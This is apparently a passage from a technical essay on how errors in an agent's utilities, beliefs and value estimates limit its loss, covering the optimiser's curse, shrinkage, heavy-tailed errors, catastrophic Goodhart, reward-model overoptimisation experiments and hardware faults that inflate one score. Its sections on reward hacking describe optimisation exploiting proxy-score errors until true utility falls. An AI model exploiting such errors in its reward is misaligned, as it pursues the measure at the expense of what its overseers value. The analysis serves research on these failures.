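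Theorem 9 starts with errors in the utility of each step. If none of these is larger than ε, the error in the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). By Lemma 8, the agent then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of an attainable 100. A larger γ raises the maximum loss and the attainable total by the same factor, so the agent never loses more than 2% of that total, however far ahead it looks. Tětek and colleagues had in mind an AI system whose utility function differs slightly from that of humans, but the mathematics is the same if the difference comes from a faulty chip.

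The bound is tight, meaning that some agent loses the full amount. Suppose one heater gives the greenhouse a utility of 1 every night and another gives 0.98, but the program scores both at 0.99. If it always picks the worse heater, it loses 0.02 a night, or 2 over 100 nights.

In Theorem 10 the errors are random. Take the same two heaters, and suppose each score comes out 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with equal chances and independently, except that no score can exceed 1. The better heater scores 1 or 0.99, and the worse one 0.99 or 0.97. They tie a quarter of the time, and otherwise the better heater wins. If ties go to the worse heater, the program loses 0.02 on a quarter of the nights, for an expected total loss of

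ε / (2(1 − γ)) = 0.5

(This calculation treats each night separately, and ignores errors in how the program scores later nights.)

The figure of 0.5 is specific to this example. If the program tossed a coin to settle ties, the expected loss would be 0.25. If it had ten heaters like the worse one, at least one of them would nearly always score 0.99, and the expected loss would rise to almost 1.

### Errors in belief

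Now suppose the program scores every outcome correctly but has slightly wrong beliefs. At each step, its probability for any event at the next step may be off by up to ε. Theorem 11 limits the loss to

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 again, this comes to 200 − 100.5 = 99.5 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is tight to within a factor of 2, using an example that we can adapt to the greenhouse. The plants are worth 1 point every night until they freeze, and nothing afterwards. One heater never fails, while the other fails on 2% of nights. The program estimates that both fail on 1% of nights, so each estimate is off by only one percentage point. It therefore rates the heaters equally and, in the worst case, always uses the unreliable one. The plants then have about an even chance of freezing within 35 nights, and the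 program loses about two thirds of the attainable total.

In Theorem 12, the belief errors are random. In its example, the worse action fails 1% of the time, and the agent takes it on at least an eighth of the steps.

| ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, attainable total 100 | Errors in utility | Errors in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the loss | 2 | 99.5 |
| Loss in the worst-case example | 2 | about 66 |
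| Expected loss in the random-error example | 0.5 | about 11 |

Errors in beliefs are worse than errors in utilities because they compound. An agent with wrong utilities still knows where each policy leads, and misjudges the utility of each step by at most ε. If ε is 0.01, the error at the hundredth step is still at most 0.01. With wrong beliefs, the future that the agent predicts can diverge from the real one. The chance that the two have diverged by step t can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is 63% after a hundred steps. Once they have diverged, the agent may expect a utility of 1 and get 0.

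This happens only when mistakes have lasting consequences. If the gardener replaced any frozen plants each morning, a belief error of 0.01 would distort each night's expected utility by at most 0.01, and the losses would add up as they do for utility errors.

Mastin and Jaillet had already published a formula equivalent to the 2020 belief bound in 2012, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*. They also derived the bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting. With a belief error of 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.9 out of 10 over ten steps, and 73 out of 100 over a hundred. With a utility error of 0.01, the limits would be 0.2 and 2. Mastin and Jaillet say the worst cases are unlikely to arise in practice.

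Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, put both kinds of error into one formula. For any fixed policy, the computed and true totals differ by at most

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_u)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_b))

where ε_u is the limit on the utility errors and ε_b the limit on the belief errors. With γ = 0.99, a utility error of 0.01 alone gives 1, a belief error of 0.01 alone gives 49.7, and both together give 50.3. To get the loss from choosing the wrong policy, we have to double these figures, as in Lemma 8. With both errors the limit is then 100.5, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. An older version of the result, the simulation lemma, gives 200. Lobel and Parr explain that its usual proof lets the agent misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, which soon amounts to more than the whole.

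Researchers disagree about how fast the loss from belief errors grows with the horizon, though perhaps only because they measure the loss differently. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the loss as growing with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, and calls errors in reward "not severe" by comparison. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the growth as linear, and linear growth as generally the best one can hope for. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the horizon when measured in points, but linearly when measured as a share of the attainable total, because that total also grows with the horizon. The share lost to utility errors doesn't grow with the horizon.

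### Errors in estimates of the future

Many agents don't work through the whole future before each choice. They store an estimate of how good each situation is, look one step ahead, and go wherever the immediate payoff plus the discounted estimate is highest. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if no estimate is off by more than ε, such an agent loses at most

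2γε / (1 − γ)

They credit Dimitri Bertsekas with a slightly looser version from 1987. They also allow for errors of up to α in the immediate payoffs, which raise the limit to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). If the stored estimates are perfect, this reduces to 2α/(1 − γ), the same formula as in Theorem 9.

The ε in Singh and Yee's bound is an error in the total value of the future, so it isn't comparable with the ε in Theorem 9. Suppose a taxi driver ends each day in one of two towns with equally good prospects, but in his notes he overrates the first by ε and underrates the second by ε. Because his notes never change, he will give up almost 2γε in fares every evening for the rest of his career to end the day in the first town.

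An agent that calculates every total from one utility function avoids this problem. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, its totals can be off by as much as 1. For errors of that size, Singh and Yee's formula gives a limit of 198 on the loss, but by Theorem 9 the agent loses at most 2. Its errors are consistent with each other, because it can overrate a town only by overrating particular things it will do there, and by no more than 0.01 a step.

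Programs often compute the stored estimates in repeated passes. On each pass, the program adds the utility of the best next step to γ times the previous pass's estimate for the state it leads to. If each pass introduces a new error of up to ε, discounting shrinks the old errors, but the total error can still build up to ε/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee's formula then gives a limit on the loss of 2γε/(1 − γ)². With our usual numbers this is 198, which is too large to guarantee anything.

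*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proved that this limit can't be improved if the agent follows the last pass's policy forever. The limit falls to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98, if the agent instead takes its first action from the last pass, its second from the pass before that, and so on back to the first pass, and then starts again. This works because the final estimates are close to the true value of following that sequence, but may be far from the value of repeating the last policy.

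A search that stops before finding the highest-scoring action adds a further loss. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* show that if the search can miss the best score by up to δ at each step, the upper bound on the loss rises by δ/(1 − γ).

### Knowing the limit on the errors

All these results assume a limit on the size of the errors. Sometimes we can derive this limit from the machine's design. If the greenhouse program rounds each bed's score to the nearest half point, each score is off by at most 0.25. The total for the twenty beds is then off by at most 5 points, so the program never loses more than 10 out of 100. But if one bit can flip in the stored total, the error can exceed a million, and a limit of two million on the loss is useless when there are only 100 points to lose. Gaussian noise has no limit, and the loss it causes depends on how many options the agent searches.

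Singh and Yee point out that nobody can compute their ε in practice, because doing so requires the optimal values that the agent is trying to approximate. In their setting, though, the change from one pass to the next, divided by 1 − γ, gives an upper limit on the error. For utilities, we could check a sample of scores by hand, but this is a poor substitute for a bound on every error. If 1,000 randomly chosen scores were all accurate to within 0.01, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all scores have larger errors. Among a million plans, that could still mean about 3,000 bad scores, and we wouldn't know how large their errors were.

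A function learned from data has a similar problem. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that every learning method has a loss of order √(Cε) for some true reward function that meets the paper's assumptions. Here ε measures how far the closest function available to the learner is from the true one, and C reflects how well the data cover the options that matter. Cutting this loss to a tenth requires cutting ε to a hundredth, whereas under the 2ε bound cutting ε to a tenth would be enough. One difference between the two cases is that a learned function can fit well overall and still be badly wrong about a few options.

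Worst-case analysis can also make errors look more harmful than they usually are. In the tight examples, every error is in the most harmful direction and every tie is broken in favour of the worse option. Tětek and colleagues used this approach because they wanted formal guarantees for powerful autonomous systems. It suits that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical agent will lose. Farahmand's result is a better guide, provided we know how often the agent faces close decisions.

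### The scale of the utilities

The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so the same error can be 0.01 on one scale and 10 on another. But its share of the range from the worst possible outcome to the best is the same on every scale. With utilities between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 is 1% of that range.

Whether 1% is small depends on what the range includes. If the walker's scale runs only from getting wet to staying dry with free hands, an error of 1% will rarely matter. If it runs from an agonising death to an ideal life, all three umbrella outcomes may differ by at most 1% of the range. An agent with that error could choose badly in every everyday decision and still stay within the 2ε bound.

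Discounting can hide a failure in the same way. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss does not necessarily mean the agent nearly succeeded. Suppose the agent's only aim is to reach a goal worth 1, ten steps away, and γ is 0.5. Reaching the goal is then worth about 0.001 at the start. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.01 might never set out, but it would lose only about 0.001, well within the limit of 0.02.

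If utilities have no upper or lower limit, the error can't be expressed as a fraction of their range. The 2ε proof requires a limit only on the errors, but that limit is hard to maintain when utilities can be of any size. Computers usually store large numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding errors grow with the numbers.

Suppose every utility can be off by 1% of its own size. A coin toss between +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 has an expected utility of 0. If the program scores the two outcomes at 1,010,000 and −990,000, the toss scores 10,000, and the program prefers it to a certain 9,999. With stakes a thousand times higher, the program would turn down a certain 9,999,999, so the loss has no fixed limit. Errors in beliefs have the same effect even if every utility is exact, since misjudging the chance of a prize by 0.01 changes the expected utility by 1% of the prize, however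 large it is.

Some options might have infinite expected utility. If two options do, the difference between their expected utilities is undefined, so "at most 2ε worse" has no meaning. Tětek and colleagues exclude such cases, but they allow the highest possible utility to grow over time, as long as it grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. With γ = 0.99, it can grow by 1% a step, because 1.01 × 0.99 is just below 1. If it grows by 2% a step, the product is above 1 and the total can be infinite.

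## What happens when the search selects the largest errors?

When an agent picks the highest-scoring option from a long list, that option's score is usually too high, and the overestimate grows with the length of the list. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to the true utilities, a longer search still finds better options on average. But if very large errors are common enough, or occur mainly in mediocre options, a longer search can lead to a worse choice.

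### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an agent scores three options, all truly worth 0, and picks the one with the highest score. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is therefore unbiased, but the highest of the three scores is 0.85 on average, so the agent on average expects 0.85 from an option worth 0.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that an agent which takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If the three true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent finds the best option 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave disappointments of 0.22 and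 0.00, because of a mistake in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, published the right ones.)

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. When oil companies bid for the same field, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win, and then often loses money.

Suppose the greenhouse program now has a list of 100 plans. We measure each plan's utility U relative to the average plan, in standard deviations, and assume that U has a standard normal distribution. The error e has the same distribution and is independent of U. This program is very noisy, because its errors are typically as large as the real differences between plans.

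Each score is the sum of a plan's true utility U and an error e, which are independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 on average. Since U and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, or about 1.77, so the plan's true utility is only about half its score.

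| Average over many lists | 100 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of the best plan | 2.51 | 4.86 |
| Computed utility of the winner | 3.55 | 6.88 |
| True utility of the winner | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| Disappointment | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| Loss compared with the best plan | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The longer search nearly doubles the true utility of the chosen plan, but also the disappointment and the loss. The disappointment and the loss have no upper limit, though they grow very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. If no error could exceed ε, the loss would be at most 2ε, however long the list.

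The loss is this large only when the noise is large. If the errors have standard deviation s, the winner's true utility averages 1/√(1 + s²) times that of the best plan. That is 71% when s = 1, but 99.5% when s = 0.1. With s = 0.1, the program would lose only about 0.01 in utility with 100 plans and 0.02 with a million.

### Disappointment and bad choices

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the "curse" is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In the example with 100 plans, the program can't improve its choice using only the scores it has, because the plan with the highest score is still the best bet. It loses 0.73 because the scores are noisy, and it would lose the same amount if it lowered its estimate of that plan's utility to correct for the optimism.

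The overestimate matters when the agent uses the winning score for something besides choosing an option. Gelman wrote a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu about decision trees, in which an agent values a plan by imagining the choices it will make later. The agent assumes it will take the option that looks better at each of those choices, and counts that option's estimated value towards the plan.

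Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed utility of 0.3, or wait and then choose between two options that are both truly worth 0. If the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the higher score averages 0.56. Waiting therefore looks better on average than the guaranteed 0.3, but an agent that waits gets 0. With 100 such options, waiting would appear to be worth 2.51 on average. An agent that plans this way overvalues keeping its options open, and the overvaluation grows with the number of options.

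### Shrinkage

To correct the overestimate, the agent can treat each score as evidence about the true utility instead of as the utility itself. Suppose that before calculating anything, it knows that plans have an average utility of 0 with variance τ², and that its errors have variance σ². When a plan scores Û, the probability density of its true utility U is proportional to

exp(−U² / 2τ²) · exp(−(Û − U)² / 2σ²)

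The first factor reflects how common plans worth U are, and the second how often an error of exactly Û − U occurs. The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives U/τ² = (Û − U)/σ², and therefore

E[U | Û] = Û · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This correction is called shrinkage because it moves each score towards what the agent expected beforehand. If the average plan is worth μ instead of 0, the agent shrinks the difference between Û and μ by the same factor. In the example with 100 plans, both variances are 1, so the agent halves every score. The winning plan's score falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is the average true value of the winning plan.

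The agent doesn't need a further correction for having chosen the highest-scoring plan. Plans that score 3.55 are worth 1.77 on average, whether they come first or lose to a plan with a higher score. Smith and Winkler explain this as a matter of conditioning on the right information. The original scores are unbiased given the true utilities, but the agent knows only the scores, so it needs estimates that are unbiased given the scores.

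Shrinkage multiplies every score by the same positive number when all the options are equally noisy, so the ranking stays the same, but it can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. For example, with a standard normal prior, a score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 3/2 = 1.5, while a score of 2 with error variance 0.1 shrinks to 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82, so the agent should take the option that scored 2.

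A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box's label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box had only one side, so its label, 50, is exact. The dice for the other nine had twenty sides, and those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so anyone who picks the highest label, 60, gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

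Another commenter wondered where the prior comes from. Here we can estimate it from the labels. The nine noisy labels have an average of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So we should keep about 5/71.5, or 7%, of each label's distance from the average. This shrinks the 60 to 49.4, so the box marked 50 is the best choice. Smith and Winkler's paper and Gelman's both use a more careful version of this method, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

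### When a very high score is bad news

The formula for shrinkage assumes that both the utilities and the errors are normally distributed. Normal distributions have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal curve but produces an error that large about once in 620 draws. Errors more than ten standard deviations above the mean are only about eight times rarer than errors more than five above it, whereas for a normal distribution they are more than 10¹⁶ times rarer.

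The shape of the error distribution's tail determines what the agent can infer from a high score. Below are the average true utilities of plans with various scores, for three kinds of error. U has a standard normal distribution in each case.

| Computed utility | Normal errors, standard deviation 1 | Errors from Student's t-distribution | Small errors, with a gross error in 1 score in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
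| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

In the last column, the errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.1, but one score in 1,000 has a gross error, with a standard deviation of 100. A score of 4 is then almost entirely trustworthy, but a score of 6 gives hardly any information about a plan's utility. Fewer than one plan in a billion is truly worth 6 or more, whereas gross errors give about four plans in a million a score between 6 and 7, so a plan that scores 6 has almost certainly had a gross error.

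When errors are heavy-tailed, shrinkage can reverse the ranking even if every option is equally noisy. An agent that knows its errors are distributed as in the last column should choose a plan that scores 4 over one that scores 6.

Will Sawin described this pattern in 2011, in a comment on jimrandomh's essay about utility functions with faulty parts. He objected to combining the parts except by adding them, because only a weighted sum guarantees that the whole ranks lotteries consistently with its parts. But he said that if we expect the parts to break sometimes, their flaws should determine how far we depart from addition. The expected actual utility should be close to the calculated utility when the calculated utility is small, but much closer to zero when it is large, which gives an S-shaped curve.

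Sawin also pointed out that checking a score is worth more when the score is large. In the last column of the table, a plan that scores 3 is almost certainly worth about 3, so a check would rarely change the choice of plan. A plan that scores 5 has about a 30% chance of being worth about 5 and a 70% chance of having a meaningless score, so a check could change the choice.

### When more search stops helping

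*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about how the average true utility of all options scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises and the search becomes more demanding. Both theorems assume that the errors are independent of the true utilities.

- If e has a heavy tail and the tail of U is sufficiently lighter, then E[U | Û ≥ t] approaches E[U]. In the limit, the selected options are no better than options picked at random.
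- If the tail of e is lighter than that of any exponential curve, and U has no upper limit, then E[U | Û ≥ t] grows without limit.

A plan that scores 10 could have a true utility of 5 and an error of 5, or a true utility of 0 and an error of 10. If true utilities and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the first combination is e²⁵ times as likely, because two moderately rare events are much more likely than one extremely rare one. If the errors instead follow Student's t-distribution, an error of 5 is only about 14 times as likely as an error of 10, while a true utility of 5 is still about 270,000 times less likely than one of 0, so almost all the plans that score 10 are ordinary plans with huge errors.

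In a list of 100 plans with errors from this t-distribution, the winner's true value is about 0.7 on average. In a list of a million, the winner usually scores more than 100, but its true value averages only about 0.03, so the program would do better to stop searching much earlier. With normal errors, the winner of a million plans had an average true value of 3.44.

Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When the tail is long, optimising the measure can be counterproductive.

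The assumption of independence is just as important. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U has a standard normal distribution. Plans with a true utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error at all. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility. But a mediocre plan has about three chances in a million of an error above 9, whereas a plan truly worth 10 or more is rarer than one in 10²³. As the threshold rises, the plans above it are therefore almost all mediocre. (Kwa and colleagues say that their average utility approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because plans near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but their point stands.)

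### Experiments with learned evaluators

Researchers can measure how much a search exploits evaluation errors in reward models, which is harder to do in people or animals. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. Picking the best of n answers is the same kind of search as the greenhouse program's, with the reward model supplying Û.

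To measure the errors, we also need U. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" to stand in for U, which avoided the expense of collecting human judgements. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

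They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original one. For the best of n answers it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 12.8 for a million. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score from picking the best of n followed the curve

d(α − βd)

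where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score therefore rises until d = α/2β and then falls, even though the proxy score is still rising. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of picking the best of n, the formula was slightly different, but the gold score again rose and then fell. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score in advance. Using a larger language model to write the answers didn't prevent the fall. The gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at about the same divergence.

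If the errors had been normal and independent of the gold scores, the gain would have been nearly proportional to d, with β close to 0. The fall could be due to heavy tails or to dependence. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but found none that scored high enough to matter. They could examine only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so gross errors might still exist. They suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment comes from dependence, because the features that inflate the proxy score may also lower the gold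 score.

The explanation matters for agents that limit their search by limiting the divergence, because heavy-tailed scores can make such a limit ineffective. Suppose an agent picks plans at random from a list whose scores follow the t-distribution above. If, once in 100,000 choices, it instead picks a plan that scores above a million, its average score rises by more than 10, while the divergence is only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails, the average score can always rise by any amount with an arbitrarily small divergence.

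The original experiment left open how much search a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took this up with larger models. A gold standard with 70 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of these comparisons. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

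√min(log M, K)

This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit when the researchers added noise to the comparisons or changed the optimisation method.

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a model in which the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the agent has no reason to think any other answer is better than average. At best, it can find the highest of 2M draws, which is at most about √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations above the mean if all the answers suit the prompt. This limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further search exploits score differences that the data can't support.

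Similar failures occur without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* trains a language model directly on people's choices, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it deteriorates in much the same way at high divergences. The survey also cites a proof that the rise and fall in true utility is inevitable for a broad class of methods like picking the best of n. The proof can't cover every kind of error, since with independent normal errors the true utility of the winner keeps rising as n grows.

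### How far a learned evaluator resembles a faulty calculation

If we take the gold standard as U, the difference between the proxy's score and the gold score is an evaluation error, usually a fixed one. The agent selects for errors in the same way whether they come from too little training data or from a faulty chip, so the optimiser's curse applies to both.

Errors in a learned reward model are likely to follow different patterns from errors in computing a utility function. A reward model tends to be most accurate on answers like those it learned from, and a strong search moves away from them. Rounding errors in a chip don't grow because a plan is unusual. The experiments therefore show that true utility can fall, but not how soon it would fall in an agent whose errors have another cause.

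A learned score can also omit something that matters. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the score covers only some of the things that have value. They proved that maximising such a score eventually drives everything the score omits to its lowest possible level. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An agent that starts with x = 3 and y = 3 and then maximises x alone reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25, although the agent could have reached 6.64. The error comes from omitting y rather than from noise, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor wouldn't change the agent's choice.

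A miscalculated utility can have this structure too. If a bug makes the greenhouse program skip bed 7, the program will favour any plan that moves heat from bed 7 to the other beds. The damage is limited because bed 7 is worth at most 5 points. Neth makes a similar criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument. If his agent had started with x = 2 and y = 2, the same search would have raised true utility from 4 to 4.25. Whether the agent ends up worse off depends on where it starts and how far the neglected things can fall.

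### Would an ideal Bayesian avoid the curse?

Some people would object that the optimiser's curse affects only agents that misuse their estimates. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay asked whether the curse meant anything more than that unbiased estimates differ from Bayesian expected values. An ideal Bayesian agent would use everything it knew about its own errors and choose the option with the highest expected utility given all the scores. Options that it expected to be worth 2 would then be worth 2 on average, whether or not they ranked first.

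This is correct, but the agent needs a correct model of its errors as well as correct reasoning. Suppose it believes that its errors have a variance of 0.25 when the variance is actually 1. It multiplies every score by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so in the list of 100 plans it expects 2.84 from the winner and gets 1.77. The mistake can be far worse if the agent gets the variance right but assumes a normal distribution when the errors come from the t-distribution. The winner among a million plans then typically scores around 117. The agent shrinks this score to about 29, but the plan's true value is about 0.03.

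Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem. Bayesian guarantees usually assume realisability, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Demski argues that this is unrealistic for an agent that is a small part of the world it is trying to model. Considering several possible utility functions doesn't necessarily help, because their weighted average is another approximate function. The average may withstand a longer search, but he sees no reason to expect it to withstand an unlimited one. *AISC team report*, an essay on softer forms of optimisation, accepts that an ideal distribution of beliefs would avoid the problem as far as the agent's knowledge allows. But it calls Bayesian reasoning intractable in practice, because the prior is hard to specify and updating it takes too much computation. The physical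 machinery that does the updating can also make errors.

Demski thinks calibration is more promising. A calibrated agent compares its past estimates with what it got and corrects any consistent bias. If plans that score 3 have repeatedly turned out to be worth 1.5, the agent can learn to halve such scores without knowing why they were too high. But it learns little about extreme scores, because it has rarely seen any. For example, with the normal errors above, the highest score averages about 4.6 among 1,000 randomly chosen plans and 6.9 among a million.

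## What can a rare but large fault do?

A rare but large fault can destroy most of the value of a maximiser's choice. If a fault inflates the score of a random option, the agent ends up with something like an average option. If the fault recurs for one particular input, the damage depends on whether the search reaches that input. A reversed sign is worse, because the agent then looks for the worst option. Engineers can make independent faults extremely rare by repeating calculations and taking a vote, but voting doesn't correct a mistake that every copy shares.

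### One wrong score

Suppose the greenhouse program scores its four plans correctly, except that a stray bit adds a million to one of the totals. The program carries out that plan, whichever it is. If the fault is equally likely to affect any of the four, the program gets (82 + 78 + 60 + 9)/4 = 57.25 points on average, which is 24.75 fewer than it would get by heating all night.

If the fault instead subtracts a million from one of the totals, it does harm only when it hits the best plan. The program then picks the next best, worth 78, for a loss of 4 points. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 1 point. Faults that raise a score are therefore much more dangerous than faults that lower one.

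An upward fault doesn't favour bad plans, so it costs the agent roughly the difference between the best plan and an average one. With normally distributed utilities, that difference is about 2.5 standard deviations for a list of 100 plans and 4.9 for a list of a million, so it grows slowly. The chance of a fault grows much faster. If each evaluation has a probability p of returning a hugely inflated score, the chance of at least one such score among n plans is

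1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is one in a billion. With a million plans, the chance is only 0.1%, and the fault hardly matters. With a billion plans, it is 63%. The best of a billion plans is worth about 6.1 on average, but the agent gets it only 37% of the time and otherwise gets an average plan, worth 0. Its expected utility is therefore about 2.2, which is less than it would get from a list of 100. (This is the same reversal that heavy-tailed errors cause.)

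A brief fault can do permanent damage if the agent acts on the wrong score in a way it cannot undo. Suppose the plants are worth 1 point a night, the discount factor is 0.99 per night, and a fault ruins the program's choice on one night in 10,000. If the plants recover by the next evening, the expected loss is 0.01 points out of a possible 100. If they die, it is about 1 point, a hundred times as much.

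### An input that always triggers the fault

Chantiel, a contributor to LessWrong, was worried about a fault that recurs. Suppose programmers have a correct mathematical specification of the utility function they want and write a bug-free program to compute it, but the program runs on imperfect hardware. When the program evaluates one possible world, W, a hardware fault makes it return 999999999. Every other world gets its correct utility, which is between 0 and 1.

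For simplicity, Chantiel assumed that the agent knows exactly which world each plan leads to. Like the greenhouse program, the agent goes through its plans one by one and keeps the best so far. A plan that leads to W replaces the best plan so far, and no later plan can beat it. The agent then starts turning the real world into W, which might be worthless according to the specification.

Chantiel's agent evaluates W just as it evaluates every other world, and its code stays the same throughout. But W is a fault-triggering input, with an evaluation error e of about a billion, while e is zero for every other world. Some commenters took this for a case of an AI system tampering with its own reward signal, but the agent doesn't tamper with anything.

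One critic replied that an ordinary search could not aim at W, because it chooses each input based on the scores of earlier ones. It has no access to the chip's design, so it can't predict which inputs would make the chip fail. The critic added that the search can't locate faults from the scores either, because a hardware fault usually depends on what the machine has just been doing as well as on the input. An optimiser would look for hardware faults only if somebody gave it a description of the hardware and set it that task.

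Chantiel answered that the search doesn't need to be directed at W. If we treat the optimiser as a black box that returns the highest-scoring input, and W has the highest score, then a good enough optimiser returns W. Chantiel and the critic disagreed about how the search works. Chantiel assumed that it covers enough of the space to probably find W, and that W gets the same false score whenever the search evaluates it. The critic assumed that the search covers only a tiny part of the space and that the scores of nearby worlds don't help it find W.

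Suppose the fault occurs only if k particular bits in the description of a world all have the right values, and the search tries descriptions at random. At a billion evaluations a second, it tries about 3 × 10¹⁶ descriptions in a year. If k is 40, it takes about twenty minutes on average to trigger the fault. If k is 64, the chance of triggering it within a year is about 0.17%, and if k is 100, the chance is about one in 40 trillion. So a blind search can find only faults that depend on fairly few bits.

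Most searches aren't blind, though. Many start from a reasonable plan and keep moving to slightly better ones, which can make a fault either easier or harder to find. When the 16-bit total wraps round, a plan truly worth −32,769 scores 32,767. Plans that are nearly as bad score close to −32,768, so a search that climbs towards higher scores will move away from them and never find the fault. A program that scores every plan on its list will find it. If scores instead rose gradually towards W, a climbing search could reach W after far fewer evaluations than a blind one.

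The critic's point about the machine's history holds for some faults but not all. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook (now Meta) traced some missing files to a single processor core. The core should have returned 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, but it returned 0 every time. It also returned 0 for 1.1⁶⁸, yet it got 1.1⁵² and 1.1⁷⁸ right. The software used such results as file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and never wrote them to the output database. The failures looked random while the work ran in several threads, but became consistent when the engineers ran it in a single thread.

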